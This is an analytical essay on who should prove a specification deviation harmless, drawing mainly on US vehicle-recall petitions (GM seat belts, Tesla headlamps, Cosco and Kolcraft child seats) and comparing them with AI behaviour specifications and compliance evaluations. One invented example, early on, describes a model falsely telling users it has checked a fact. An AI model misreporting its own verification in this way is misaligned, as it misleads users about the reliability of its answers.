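# Who should bear the burden of proving an AI specification violation harmless

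## Specifications, deviations and burdens of proof

A specification is a written statement of what a product must do or be. A legislature, a regulator or the company that makes the product may write it. Products miss their specifications fairly often, usually by a little. A company that measures such a deviation can fix the product, or leave it alone and make a harmlessness claim, which is a claim that the deviation is real but does not matter to safety. Car makers in the United States have filed harmlessness claims for decades with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and must prove them. AI developers have begun to publish specifications for their models and to measure how well the models follow them, so AI regulators will need a way to handle harmlessness claims from developers.

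US rules allow a low-beam headlamp to send at most 125 candela (a unit of light intensity in a given direction) into the zone that begins 10 degrees above the horizontal. In 2024 Tesla reported that the lamps on about 19,900 of its cars sent up to 230.1 candela there, and asked the regulator to accept that the excess was harmless. NHTSA (2026) rejected the request because Tesla had not met its "burden of persuasion", and Tesla had to recall the cars.

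Suppose an AI developer publishes a document on how its model should behave, and one rule forbids the model to tell a user it has checked a fact when it has not. The developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds that the model breaks the rule in 30 of them. It publishes the figure, keeps the model in service and says that the breaches concern trivial facts and hurt nobody. This case is invented, but OpenAI has published figures of a similar kind for its own models, without arguing that the breaches were harmless.

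Neither company disputes the deviation. But Tesla had broken a federal rule and needed a regulator's permission to leave the cars as they were, while the developer has broken its own rule and, on these facts, needs no one's permission. The numbers also differ in kind, because Tesla's 230.1 candela is a measurement of a lamp and the developer's 0.3 percent comes from counting conversations.

### Standards, self-certification and recall

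A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) is a binding rule that NHTSA adopts after public notice and comment, and it usually contains a numerical limit and a test. The seat belt standard, for instance, requires the retractor (the spool that releases the belt) to lock before the webbing extends 25 mm when a tester accelerates the retractor at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

NHTSA's *General Motors Corporation; Ruling on Petition for Determination of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2004) recounts how the agency arrived at 0.7 g. The figure began at 0.5 g. In 1970 the agency proposed 2.0 g, because belts that lock too readily tighten on people, who may then stop wearing them. Commenters thought 2.0 g too high, and in 1971 the agency settled on 0.7 g, which General Motors had suggested. Numbers like this are compromises, and a belt that locks at 0.75 g is presumably not very dangerous,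 so a claim that a deviation is harmless can be true. NHTSA nonetheless starts by presuming that a product outside the limit carries more risk than the agency decided to accept when it wrote the standard.

In the United States, a new car can go on sale without government approval once its maker certifies, on a label permanently fixed to the vehicle, that it meets every applicable standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the maker may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. NHTSA chooses vehicles to test and pursues the maker if one fails. Because makers certify their own vehicles, they often know about a deviation before the regulator does and hold most of the data on it.

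A failure to meet an FMVSS is a noncompliance. A defect is a safety fault, which a vehicle can have even if it meets every standard. NHTSA can also act on a defect in technology that no standard covers, provided the risk is unreasonable. Because a safety defect by definition involves a risk, anyone who alleges one has to show that risk. To allege a noncompliance, it is enough to show that the product failed to meet the standard, and it is then up to the manufacturer to argue that the failure was not dangerous.

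Either finding normally leads to a recall, which in American law consists of a notice to owners and a remedy. The U.S. Code requires the notice to describe the fault, evaluate the safety risk and explain how to get the remedy. This can be awkward for a company that has just argued there was no risk. For example, the recall report on the Teslas, quoted in Gizmodo's *Tesla Has to Fix 20,000 Vehicles With Too-Bright Headlights*, warned of reduced visibility and a higher risk of a crash. The manufacturer may choose to repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price less depreciation, and the Code requires it to do so "without charge" unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice.

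Recalls are routine, with more than 390 million vehicles recalled since 1966 by NHTSA's count. Larger recalls tend to take longer to remedy. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026), 79 percent of the vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy in less than two months, but those recalls covered only 53 percent of the vehicles. A manufacturer that thinks a recall is unnecessary can file an inconsequentiality petition, which asks NHTSA to excuse it from both the notice and the remedy.

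### Production, persuasion and the standard of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Justice O'Connor distinguished the two in her opinion for the Supreme Court in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). That case, about a Maryland schoolboy, shows the effect of the burden of persuasion more clearly than car cases do.

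Brian Schaffer had learning and language disabilities. The county school system offered him a place at a public middle school for 1998–99. His parents thought he needed small, self-contained classes, so they sent him to a private school and asked the county to pay. An administrative law judge heard well-qualified experts on both sides, who disagreed mainly about whether Brian had a particular difficulty processing sound. The judge put the burden of proof on the parents and ruled against them.

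A federal court then held that the county school system bore the burden of proof, and sent the case back to the same judge. According to *Weast v. Schaffer* (U.S. District Court, D. Maryland, 2002), he reviewed the same record, with no new evidence from either side. He found the experts' evidence on the sound-processing question evenly balanced, but this time he accepted the parents' expert and rejected the county's because, he said, the county now carried the burden. The parents won, although he awarded them only half the tuition because he thought they had never meant to work with the school.

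It is not a perfectly clean experiment. The school system complained that the judge had rewritten his findings with nothing new in front of him, and he does seem to have looked harder at one expert's qualifications the second time. Still, he wrote on both occasions that the evidence did not decide the case, and he reached opposite results. (The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, as the party seeking relief.)

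O'Connor remarked that very few cases will be in balance, which may well be right for school hearings, where each side brings witnesses. But a decision-maker can also be unable to decide because hardly any evidence exists. If nobody has tested an over-bright headlamp in fog, neither side can show much about its effects there, and whoever carries the burden of persuasion on that point loses.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the question of who bears the burden, is how sure the decision-maker must be before that party has met it. American civil courts by default require a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard that courts reserve for unusual cases, such as taking away a person's citizenship. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to prove that its sales representatives fell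 under an exemption from overtime pay. The trial court required clear and convincing evidence, and the distributor lost. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a preponderance was enough and sent the case back, but the burden stayed on the employer.

A little arithmetic shows how the burden and the standard interact. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that a deviation is harmless, and let *t* be the standard of proof written as a probability. (Courts do not write it this way, but it helps.)

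- If the maker must prove harmlessness, the maker wins when *p* > *t*.
- If the regulator must prove harm, the regulator wins when 1 − *p* > *t*, so the maker wins whenever *p* ≥ 1 − *t*.

At *t* = 0.5 the outcomes differ only at an exact tie, as O'Connor points out. At *t* = 0.75 they differ for every *p* from 0.25 to 0.75, and many honest estimates would fall in that range. So who carries the burden matters far more under a high standard of proof than under a low one.

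By default, US courts place the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief, and they may also place it on a party claiming an exemption. A car maker that asks NHTSA to excuse it from a recall is both seeking relief and claiming an exemption.

### Requirements on AI models

"The model broke its requirements" means different things depending on whether the requirements come from the law, a safety framework or a behaviour specification.

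Legislatures, or regulators they have empowered, write the legal requirements, and a public authority can enforce them with penalties or orders. These requirements are the nearest counterpart to an FMVSS, but the likeness is loose because AI statutes contain little that a tester could check the way a laboratory checks a lamp against a 125-candela requirement.

In a safety framework, an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and which safeguards must be in place once a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. The developer writes the framework, interprets it and can amend it, so the document alone binds the developer about as much as the developer chooses. Legislators can make compliance mandatory, as California's did in 2025 when they required the largest developers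 to publish a framework and follow it. Under such a law, the developer still chooses the content but the state can punish a breach, which gives the developer some reason to word its commitments loosely.

A behaviour specification is also written by the developer, but it sets out how the model should act. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior"; Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Some of the rules concern serious harms. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* cites OpenAI's rule that models should never generate sexual content involving minors, and Anthropic's that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Other rules concern tone and style. OpenAI's staff have called the Model Spec a "north star", which suggests an aim rather than a fixed limit. A breach of an aspiration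 about style is easier to excuse than a breach of an absolute prohibition in the same document.

Nobody outside the company can ordinarily enforce a behaviour specification as such. Chan, who works at the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report how far their models adhere to their specifications, which suggests that they are not already required to. An outsider may still have a remedy if the same conduct also breaks a law. An answer that helps someone build a weapon could breach a behaviour specification, show that a safeguard in a safety framework had failed, and violate a statute. A claim that the answer was harmless would then have up to three audiences.

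### A measurement on a part and a rate over outputs

A headlamp has a definite brightness, so two bench tests of the same lamp should give similar readings. Tesla's supplier tested 25 lamps for each side of the car. The results varied from lamp to lamp, but each lamp had its own figure that anyone could compare with 125.

There is no comparable figure for whether a model follows a rule. Its answers depend partly on chance, its inputs nearly always differ, and it can follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next without being altered. A tester therefore has to collect many outputs and count how many break the rule.

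*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures compliance with its Model Spec. The company wrote 596 short test conversations to cover the text-only parts of the document. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with only a single haiku, and the user asks for three. A compliant answer contains one haiku. A second model grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median score of 6 or 7 is a pass. The older GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

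The test results don't show that GPT-5.4 Thinking misbehaves in 13 percent of real conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn that the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how people really use the models, and their test conversations leave out adversarial tricks. The pass rate depends on the model, the prompts, the grader and the pass mark. If OpenAI counted a 5 as a pass, the pass rate could rise without any change in the model. A headlamp reading also depends on the test procedure, but the regulator fixed that procedure in the standard, whereas the developer chose this one.

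Small breach rates also add up. The invented developer's model breaks its rule in 0.3 percent of conversations. If real conversations resemble the test ones and breaches are independent, a user who has 200 conversations has a chance of 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45 percent, of meeting at least one breach. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce about 30,000 breaches a day. Independence is probably the weakest assumption. Breaches are likely to cluster around particular subjects or phrasings, so that some users meet them constantly and most never do, which an average rate does not show.

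Vehicle cases can involve rates too. In the seat belt case, General Motors estimated that about 271 of some 3.74 million belt assemblies had a broken locking mechanism, or roughly one in 13,800. But that is a rate across parts. An inspector could find out whether a given belt had the broken mechanism, and an owner with a sound belt would not have a broken one on the next trip. NHTSA accordingly refused to count the defect's rarity in the company's favor, and asked about the risk to an occupant who did have a bad belt. A developer cannot separate affected users from unaffected ones beforehand, because they all share one model and any of them may get the bad answer.

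## How a manufacturer asks to be excused from a vehicle recall

NHTSA's power to excuse a manufacturer from a recall comes from two almost identical provisions of federal law. Section 30118(d), in *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, covers the notice to owners, and section 30120(h) covers the free remedy. Under both, the Secretary of Transportation "shall exempt" a manufacturer that applies if the Secretary decides that the defect or noncompliance is inconsequential to motor vehicle safety. The Secretary has delegated this job to NHTSA.

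The word "shall" means that NHTSA cannot refuse an exemption once it is persuaded. But if it can't decide, the manufacturer must still carry out the recall. Neither provision mentions a burden of proof, yet the wording puts one on the manufacturer, as NHTSA reminded petitioners in *Volkswagen Group of America, Inc., Grant of Petition* (2025).

Only the manufacturer can request an exemption from a recall, not an owner or a dealer, and NHTSA can't grant one on its own initiative. NHTSA's *Supporting Statement for Petitions for Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2018) acknowledges that the agency sometimes already has the data that would support an exemption. Even then, the manufacturer must apply, but it can point to that data and add its arguments.

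The application must also concern a noncompliance or a safety defect in a vehicle or its equipment. In 1995 a lawyer for a vehicle importer petitioned over breaches of the rules for registered importers. NHTSA replied that there was "no legal basis" for the petition, because the breaches did not involve a noncompliant or defective vehicle.

### The report and the petition

Under Part 573 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), a manufacturer has five working days to report a noncompliance to NHTSA after determining that it exists. The first report must at least identify the vehicles and describe the fault and the safety risk. The manufacturer must add its test results, the number of vehicles and the percentage it expects to have the fault as soon as it has them. If it intends to petition to be excused from the recall, it must say so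 in the report.

When the manufacturer finds the problem itself, the five days run from its own determination, so a company that is slow to decide also delays the deadline. As a partial check, Part 573 requires the manufacturer to give the date of every test or observation that pointed to a noncompliance, which lets NHTSA see how long the company took to decide.

The manufacturer must file its petition within 30 days of the determination. Part 556, which NHTSA adopted in the Code of Federal Regulations (1977), requires the manufacturer to describe the vehicles and the noncompliance, attach its Part 573 report and set out "all data, views, and arguments" in support. If NHTSA found the problem, the manufacturer may still petition within 30 days of receiving the agency's notice, and doing so does not concede that the noncompliance exists.

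The manufacturer carries the burden of production from the start, but Part 556 sets no minimum amount of evidence. NHTSA told the White House budget office, which reviews federal paperwork requirements, that each manufacturer may take on "as much or as little burden as it believes is necessary". According to NHTSA's 2018 statement, petitions usually run to three or four pages and take about five hours to prepare. At $30 an hour, that is $150 each, or $4,500 a year for the 30 petitions NHTSA expected from the whole industry. NHTSA's *Supporting Statement for Petitions for Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2011) contains the same estimates of length and hours, so the agency does not seem to have reassessed them.

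Five hours is believable for a petition about a misprinted label. Volkswagen reported one such error on some Audis and petitioned on the same day. The tire placard gave a pressure for a spare tire that the cars did not have, where the standard called for the word "none". But five hours can't include the testing behind a serious technical claim. In the seat belt case, General Motors relied on braking tests, a rollover simulation, and 30 frontal sled tests, in which a test rig reproduces the deceleration of a crash.

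Thirty days is also short for work of that kind, but manufacturers only have to file their petitions by then, and in practice NHTSA lets them add evidence later. General Motors replaced its seat belt petition about three months after filing it, and the company and its supplier met NHTSA's staff four times to go through test results. Daimler Coaches petitioned in August 2020 over the lighting of dashboard controls in its buses, amended the petition that October, and sent three more submissions in early 2021.

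### Notice, comment and decision

NHTSA then publishes a summary of the petition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments, in recent cases for 30 days. The petitioner or anyone else may ask for a public meeting, but Part 556 describes the meeting as an "informal, nonadversary, fact-finding proceeding" with no formal pleadings or opposing parties. NHTSA may also base its decision on material from outside the meeting.

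No one is assigned to argue against the manufacturer, and often no one chooses to. NHTSA received no comments on the petitions about the General Motors seat belts, the Audi placards or the Daimler buses. In many civil cases, a party can expect to win by default if its opponent never appears, but a manufacturer petitioning NHTSA can't. NHTSA wrote in the seat belt ruling that a lack of opposing argument and data "does not require us to grant a manufacturer's petition", and that it would rely on its own knowledge of safety systems.

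Daimler asked to be excused from recalling about 538 motorcoaches. The symbol on their hazard-light switch did not light up, and drivers could not dim the symbols for the defroster and some heating controls. Daimler argued that the hazard switch was large, red and close to the driver, and that professional drivers would know where to find it. It supplied photographs and said the heating controls caused no glare when tested in a dark tunnel.

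NHTSA's denial in the Federal Register (2026) reports no tests by the agency. NHTSA objected that a dark tunnel doesn't reproduce the changing light on real roads and that drivers differ in how well they adapt to it. It also reasoned that a driver in an emergency might lose two seconds looking for an unlit switch, though it cited no measurement for that figure. Daimler lost even though it had the only test evidence in the case. I doubt this record would have been enough if NHTSA had been required to prove that the unlit switch was dangerous.

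NHTSA publishes its reasons for each grant or denial, and it can grant a petition for some vehicles and deny it for others. In the seat belt case, it excused the manufacturer from recalling the pickups and large sport utility vehicles, about 80 percent of the total, but not the smaller models, whose backup locking mechanism was less sensitive.

The public does not always see the evidence. NHTSA granted General Motors confidentiality for the test presentations in the seat belt case, and its ruling described them only in general terms. Yet NHTSA told the budget office in its 2018 statement that it treats everything filed under Part 556 as public. The supplier presented the rollover results in November 2002, about three months after the comment period closed, so outside engineers had no chance to challenge them before the decision.

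### While the petition is pending

The regulations deal only indirectly with the period when a petition is pending. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification pursuant to a manufacturer's decision* requires a manufacturer to notify owners unless NHTSA has exempted it. Read alone, that would require a manufacturer to write to owners before NHTSA had decided its petition.

But the deadlines in Part 573 make sense only if a manufacturer may hold back the notices while NHTSA considers its petition. Once a denial is published, the manufacturer has five federal business days to tell NHTSA when it will notify owners. A manufacturer that announces a petition but does not file one must supply those dates by the end of the 30-day filing period.

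The manufacturer's burden of persuasion therefore does not help owners until NHTSA decides. Until then, the manufacturer is in practice excused from the recall, and owners may not know that there is anything to repair. The wait matters because it can last years. The Daimler and Audi petitions, both filed in 2020, each took more than five years, although NHTSA told the budget office in 2011 and 2018 that it generally decides within 120 days.

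A long wait may also leave some owners without the free repair, because of the 15-year limit. The oldest of Daimler's buses dates from May 2009, and NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026. The limit is counted back from "notice" under section 30118(c) of the U.S. Code, which covers both the manufacturer's notice to the government and its notice to owners. If it is counted from the notice to owners, the oldest buses passed the limit while the petition was pending.

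A manufacturer with a weak case thus has some reason to file anyway, since a short petition is cheap and postpones an expensive recall. But the petition also draws public attention to the noncompliance, and the company can't freely sell the affected vehicles still in stock.

### Vehicles that have not been sold

When NHTSA excused Volkswagen from a recall over misprinted Audi placards, it explained that sections 30118(d) and 30120(h) let it waive only the duties to notify and to remedy. The exemption therefore applied only to cars that Volkswagen no longer controlled when it determined that they were noncompliant. Once Volkswagen had told dealers about the misprint, they still could not sell the noncompliant cars on their lots.

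Under the U.S. Code, a dealer who has received a recall notice about a new vehicle may sell it only after the fault has been fixed. The Code's *Defects and noncompliance found before sale to purchaser* may also require the manufacturer to buy the vehicle back at the price the dealer paid, plus transport and at least 1 percent a month from the date of the notice. Volkswagen avoided these consequences by promising to correct the placards on cars at the factory and at dealers before sale.

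The same wrong placard can stay on a car that has already been sold but is unlawful on one still in a showroom. This difference makes sense because it is much easier to fix a car before sale than to trace its owner afterwards. The rule also stops a manufacturer from treating a successful petition as permission to keep selling vehicles that don't meet the standard. A company that thinks the standard is too strict has to ask NHTSA to change it.

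### Appeal and rescission

Outsiders can't file a petition, but they can appeal the decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposition of petition* (1977), "any interested person" may appeal a grant or a denial by sending written data, views or arguments, including new evidence, to the head of NHTSA.

General Motors asked NHTSA to excuse it from recalling 201,472 Buicks, some of which had headlamps that sent too little light upward to meet the minimum for illuminating overhead road signs. Its original petition relied partly on tests by Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, which General Motors said the lamps had passed. The company didn't supply the test data, so NHTSA obtained them itself. They showed four initial failures, which disappeared after the testers re-aimed the lamps by a quarter of a degree, as the standard allows. NHTSA took this as a sign that the design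 was marginal. It denied the petition in July 2001 because General Motors had not met its burden of persuasion.

NHTSA's *General Motors Corporation; Notice of Appeal of Denial of Petition* (2002) describes the new evidence the company offered in its appeal. It had tested 42 headlamps from used cars, and all met the minimum, apparently because weathered lenses scatter more light. Two outside lighting experts had also calculated that any two of the original test lamps together gave more than twice the minimum for a single lamp. NHTSA opened a new comment period on this evidence.

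General Motors could have commissioned the experts' calculation before the first decision, because the calculation used test results from 1999. A right to appeal with new evidence is fair to a company that discovers something late, but it also lets a company file a weak case first and improve it once NHTSA has explained what was missing. Part 556 limits this advantage somewhat, because the recall duties remain in force after a denial and the regulation has no exception for a manufacturer that appeals.

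NHTSA can also rescind a grant or a denial at any time if it receives new data, after another round of notice and comment. But a grant relieves the manufacturer of "any further responsibility" for notice and remedy, and Part 556 does not require it to keep testing or to report later crashes that might bear on the exemption. Anyone who wants NHTSA to reconsider a grant will therefore usually have to find new data without the manufacturer's help, which in effect shifts the burden of production to them.

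### European and Australian rules

The European Union has no close equivalent of the inconsequentiality petition. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, a national authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. If vehicles on the market do not conform, Article 14 requires the manufacturer to take corrective measures immediately. Article 52 distinguishes vehicles that present a serious risk from those that merely fail to comply. The authority must still require correction of the second group, but within a reasonable period proportionate to the seriousness of the noncompliance.

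A European manufacturer that shows that a deviation is minor can therefore gain time to correct it, while an American one can avoid the recall altogether. The burden of proof also differs, because a European authority must find a serious risk before using the more urgent procedure, but it can require a correction for noncompliance alone.

Under Australia's Motor Vehicle Standards Act 1989, since replaced, the minister could approve vehicles that did not meet the national standards if satisfied that they fell short only in "minor and inconsequential" respects. Doubt therefore counted against the applicant, much as it does at NHTSA. But the Australian applicant had to wait for the minister's decision before supplying the vehicles, so the delay fell on the company rather than on people already driving them.

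## The question the vehicle regulator asks

Congress told NHTSA to excuse manufacturers from recalls over "inconsequential" noncompliances, but neither the statute nor NHTSA's regulations define the word. The agency still applies the test it set out in its 2004 ruling on the General Motors seat belts. In June 2026 NHTSA cited that ruling when it refused to excuse a retailer, Harbor Freight Tools, from recalling only about 3,832 trailer lighting units.

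NHTSA considers the risk to an individual who has the noncompliant product and experiences the kind of event the standard guards against, such as a crash. The manufacturer has to show that this person's risk is not significantly greater than that of someone with a compliant product. Showing that few people have the noncompliant product does not help the manufacturer's case.

### The presumption from rulemaking

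By law, a safety standard must be objective and practicable and must "meet the need for motor vehicle safety". That finding, which NHTSA makes for each standard, is the basis for its presumption that a noncompliant product carries too much risk. A manufacturer that offers no evidence about consequences loses to this presumption. (A behaviour specification that an AI developer writes for itself has no such process behind it.)

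The presumption is only as strong as the reasons for the number, which are sometimes good. NHTSA's *Cosco, Inc.; Denial of Application for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (1999) describes how the agency limited the force needed to open a child seat's buckle after a crash. It first set the limit at 20 pounds, in 1979. But a Swedish study had found that women needed both hands to open a buckle at 18 pounds, while 95 percent of the women tested could open one at 15.6 pounds with one hand. NHTSA lowered the limit to 16 pounds in 1985. Some parents with only one hand free will probably be unable to open a buckle that takes 17.5 pounds.

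The 0.7 g limit for seat belts has weaker support. NHTSA's *General Motors Corporation; Denial of Application for Determination of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2001) quotes General Motors' 1970 argument for that figure. Drivers often brake hard just before a crash, and the car may then slow at well under 1 g. If the belt doesn't lock then, the occupant can slide forward and the belt may be fully extended by the time of impact. This is a good reason to set the limit below 1 g, but it doesn't favor 0.7 over 0.8. The presumption therefore supports the view that a late-locking belt is worse than a compliant one, but doesn't show how much worse.

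### Labels and performance requirements

Manufacturers rebut the presumption more easily when the mistake is on a label. NHTSA has granted petitions over misspelled words and wrong type sizes where the manufacturer showed that the mistake was unlikely to mislead anyone, especially if people could find the right information elsewhere. In 2002, for example, DaimlerChrysler had left the rim size out of the tire designation on 28,265 minivans, whose labels read "P215/65R" instead of "P215/65R16". According to the Federal Register notice, NHTSA granted the petition because the same label gave the rim size in another place.

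For performance requirements, NHTSA called the burden "more substantial and difficult to meet" and said it had not excused many breaches. It had excused some that drivers would barely notice, such as headlamps with slightly less long-range visibility than the standard required and a high-mounted brake light that came on briefly when the driver pressed the hazard button all the way down. NHTSA did not explain in the ruling why this burden should be heavier. A likely reason is that finding out what a slow seat belt does to a person in a crash takes testing, while anyone can read a faulty label and judge whether it misleads.

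Even so, a manufacturer can have its application denied over a missing sentence. NHTSA's *Kolcraft Enterprises, Inc.; Denial of Application for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (1999) concerned the instructions for 706,068 child seats. The instructions warned parents not to put a rear-facing seat in front of an air bag and explained why, but they left out a required statement telling owners of cars with passenger air bags to consult the car's manual. Kolcraft argued that its instructions already covered everything that mattered.

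NHTSA replied that only the car's maker could say where a child seat should go in that car. It added that 15 children in rear-facing seats had died between 1995 and 1998 in crashes where an air bag deployed at their seating position. It did not say that any of them had been in a Kolcraft seat, or that the missing statement would have saved them. Although the deaths are strong evidence that putting a child seat in the wrong place can be fatal, they are weak evidence that this omission would lead a parent to do it. Kolcraft, which carried the burden of proof, had no evidence on that point either.

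### The General Motors seat belts

The belts in the 2004 case had two locks. The main lock responded to sudden deceleration of the vehicle and met the 0.7 g standard. A backup lock, which the standard did not require, responded to the speed at which the occupant's body pulled out the webbing. Rough handling could disable the main lock and leave only the backup. The supplier, TK Holdings, learned of the problem in January 2002, when a Belgian test facility returned some belts with broken locks. General Motors had designed the backup in the pickups and large sport utility vehicles with European rules in mind, so it locked at 2.0 g, compared with 3.0 g in the smaller models, which General Motors made only for the American market.

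General Motors argued first that bad belts were rare. According to its petition, summarised in the Federal Register, shipping had broken about 58 locks per million, and fitting the belts to seats had broken another 32. From mid-January 2002 the supplier inspected every belt on arrival at the seat factories, so only the damage from fitting remained. General Motors applied these rates to the two front belts in each of about 1.87 million vehicles and estimated that 271 belts were bad, or about 0.007 percent. It also calculated that less than one person was likely to suffer a moderate to severe injury as a result.

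NHTSA did not dispute the arithmetic. It held that the percentage of occupants affected was "irrelevant". The disagreement is easier to follow in symbols. Let *N* be the number of belts, *q* the share that are bad, *c* the chance that a belt's user has a crash in which the lock matters, and *d* the extra chance of injury in that crash if the belt is bad. Then:

expected extra injuries = *N* × *q* × *c* × *d*

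General Motors relied on the whole product, which was small mainly because *q* was tiny. NHTSA's test depends only on whether *d* is significant, and leaves out *N*, *q* and *c*. Leaving out *q* is harder to justify than leaving out *c*, which makes sense because almost any crash protection looks trivial if one counts all the drivers who never crash.

The company's second argument, about *d*, succeeded for most of the vehicles. TK Holdings had run frontal sled tests with two dummies, one the size of an average man and one the size of a six-year-old. The table compares some of the results for belts with only the backup lock with those for compliant belts.

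| Test | Backup lock | Extra webbing | Delay in locking | Extra forward head movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dummy, 16 km/h | 2.0 g | 2.5 mm | 5 ms | none |
| Adult dummy, 16 km/h | 3.0 g | 25 mm | 6 ms | 47 mm |
| Adult dummy, 32 km/h | 2.0 g | 5 mm | none | none |
| Adult dummy, 32 km/h | 3.0 g | 39.4 mm | 6 ms | 21 mm |
| Child dummy, 16 km/h | 2.0 g | 3.8 mm | 3.5 ms | 3.8 mm |
| Child dummy, 16 km/h | 3.0 g | 25 mm | 13 ms | 65 mm |

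The ruling gives the last figure as both 65 mm and 0.65 inches (about 16.5 mm), so one must be a misprint. The adult figures come from only one or two tests each. Still, the 2.0 g belts behaved almost like compliant ones, and the 3.0 g belts let out roughly five to ten times as much extra webbing as the 2.0 g belts.

The 3.0 g belts were less obviously dangerous in a frontal crash. The dummies' injury readings did not rise significantly with either backup lock, and they stayed well below the maximum values in the crash protection standard. These results do not settle the matter, because NHTSA was comparing the noncompliant belts with compliant ones, and a belt can be clearly worse than a compliant one while the dummy's readings remain within the legal limits.

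No sled test was faster than 32 km/h, so for more severe frontal crashes NHTSA relied on an engineering argument from TK Holdings. The company said that a harder crash pulls the webbing out faster, so the backup locks sooner and behaves more like the main lock. NHTSA thought this likely, although the published figures support it only in part. Between 16 and 32 km/h, the extra head movement with the 3.0 g belts fell by more than half, but the extra webbing increased.

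The supplier also ran hard-braking tests at three speeds, using human volunteers and dummies. The tests showed very little extra webbing, and NHTSA concluded that the fault was unlikely to add significant risk during braking in any of the vehicles.

NHTSA's decision on the smaller models depended on rollovers. In July 2002 General Motors conceded that a bad belt would probably lock later in a rollover, and that it had "no way to be sure how great a difference there would be". TK Holdings estimated the difference in November by simulating a gentle rollover. NHTSA accepted this as the worst case for this fault, because a violent rollover would make the backup lock sooner. The 3.0 g belts increased head movement over compliant belts by about twice as much as the 2.0 g belts did. NHTSA found that the 3.0 g belts significantly increased the risk to occupants in a rollover and that the 2.0 g belts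 probably did not.

So the line between a harmless deviation and a dangerous one fell somewhere between a certain distance and about double that. The distances were confidential, and NHTSA did not say how much extra movement it would have accepted, so the next manufacturer has to guess the limit.

The 2001 denial concerned 463,513 small pickups and sport utility vehicles in which a burr on a plastic part made some belts lock late, though they always locked at or below 1.2 g. NHTSA refused to excuse those belts, yet three years later it excused belts that locked at 2.0 g. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, since the second describes a backup lock that responds to the webbing. But the evidence was also much better in the second case. In 2001 NHTSA worried about occupants moving forward during hard braking and complained that General Motors supplied no injury data from frontal crash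 tests. In the later case the company supplied braking tests and dummy readings.

### How NHTSA came to ignore rarity

The 2004 ruling took its rule about rarity from the Cosco case. In NHTSA's tests of Cosco's child seats, one buckle opened during the simulated crash and another needed 17.5 pounds of force to open afterwards. Cosco determined that 206,353 seats were noncompliant and asked to be excused from a recall. It had commissioned its own tests, and in 40 that counted, four buckles opened during the simulated crash and four were too stiff afterwards. Cosco called this a small percentage and blamed anomalies in the test procedure.

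NHTSA did not think 20 percent was small, and it said the percentage was "not relevant" anyway, because Cosco's argument concerned how many seats were faulty, not what would happen to a child in a faulty one. In most of the tests where the buckle opened, the dummy's head moved farther than the standard allowed, and at least once the dummy came out of the seat.

Cosco would have lost under almost any test, so NHTSA did not need its remark about percentages to decide the case. The remark became more important later. In its 2001 denial, NHTSA cited Cosco and wrote that arguments from small numbers "generally will not justify" a grant. In the 2004 ruling it dropped the word "generally", and specified that it was concerned with occupants who experience the type of event the standard was designed for. By then it was applying to one belt in 13,800 a rule that it had first stated about one seat in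 five. (The burden of persuasion was older. A notice in the Federal Register records that NHTSA had used the phrase in 1994, in denying an earlier Cosco petition about flammable materials, although it reversed that denial on appeal.)

### Whether rarity should count

NHTSA's practical reason for ignoring rarity is that often nobody can tell which units are bad. An owner who can't tell whether her seat belt works can't protect herself, so she needs a notice and an inspection. There is also a fairness argument, since the standard applies to every car and the owner of a car with a broken lock paid for one that worked. Her risk in a crash is the same whether 271 other people have the same problem or 271,000 do.

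Two further arguments support the rule. First, the estimate of rarity comes from the manufacturer. General Motors based its figure on its supplier's inspections, which NHTSA could not easily have repeated across 1.87 million vehicles, whereas a sled test needs only a few belts. Second, rare faults accumulate. Suppose a car has 100 regulated parts, and NHTSA excuses any fault that affects no more than one part in 13,800. If the faults are independent, up to about one car in 140 could have at least one fault.

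The case against the rule is that a recall costs money and is meant to reduce injuries, so it seems odd to ignore how many injuries it will prevent. The recall that followed the 2004 ruling covered 261,801 vehicles, according to its record, *Gm/fmvss 209/seat belt assemblies*. Dealers were to inspect both front belts and replace any that were bad. At the company's estimated rate, about 38 belts were bad, or one for every 6,900 vehicles.

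If each inspection cost $20 (an invented figure, and probably a low one), the recall cost about $5.2 million. By General Motors' calculation, all 271 bad belts would have injured less than one person, so the recall cost more than $5.2 million for each injury it prevented. NHTSA's practical argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because dealers have to inspect more good units when it is harder to tell them from bad ones.

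A recall can also do harm. Cosco argued that frequent recalls lead parents to believe child seats are unsafe and stop using them. It offered no figures, and NHTSA answered only that a child is usually safer in a faulty seat than in none. But if even a few parents reacted as Cosco feared, a recall over a very rare fault could injure more children than it protected.

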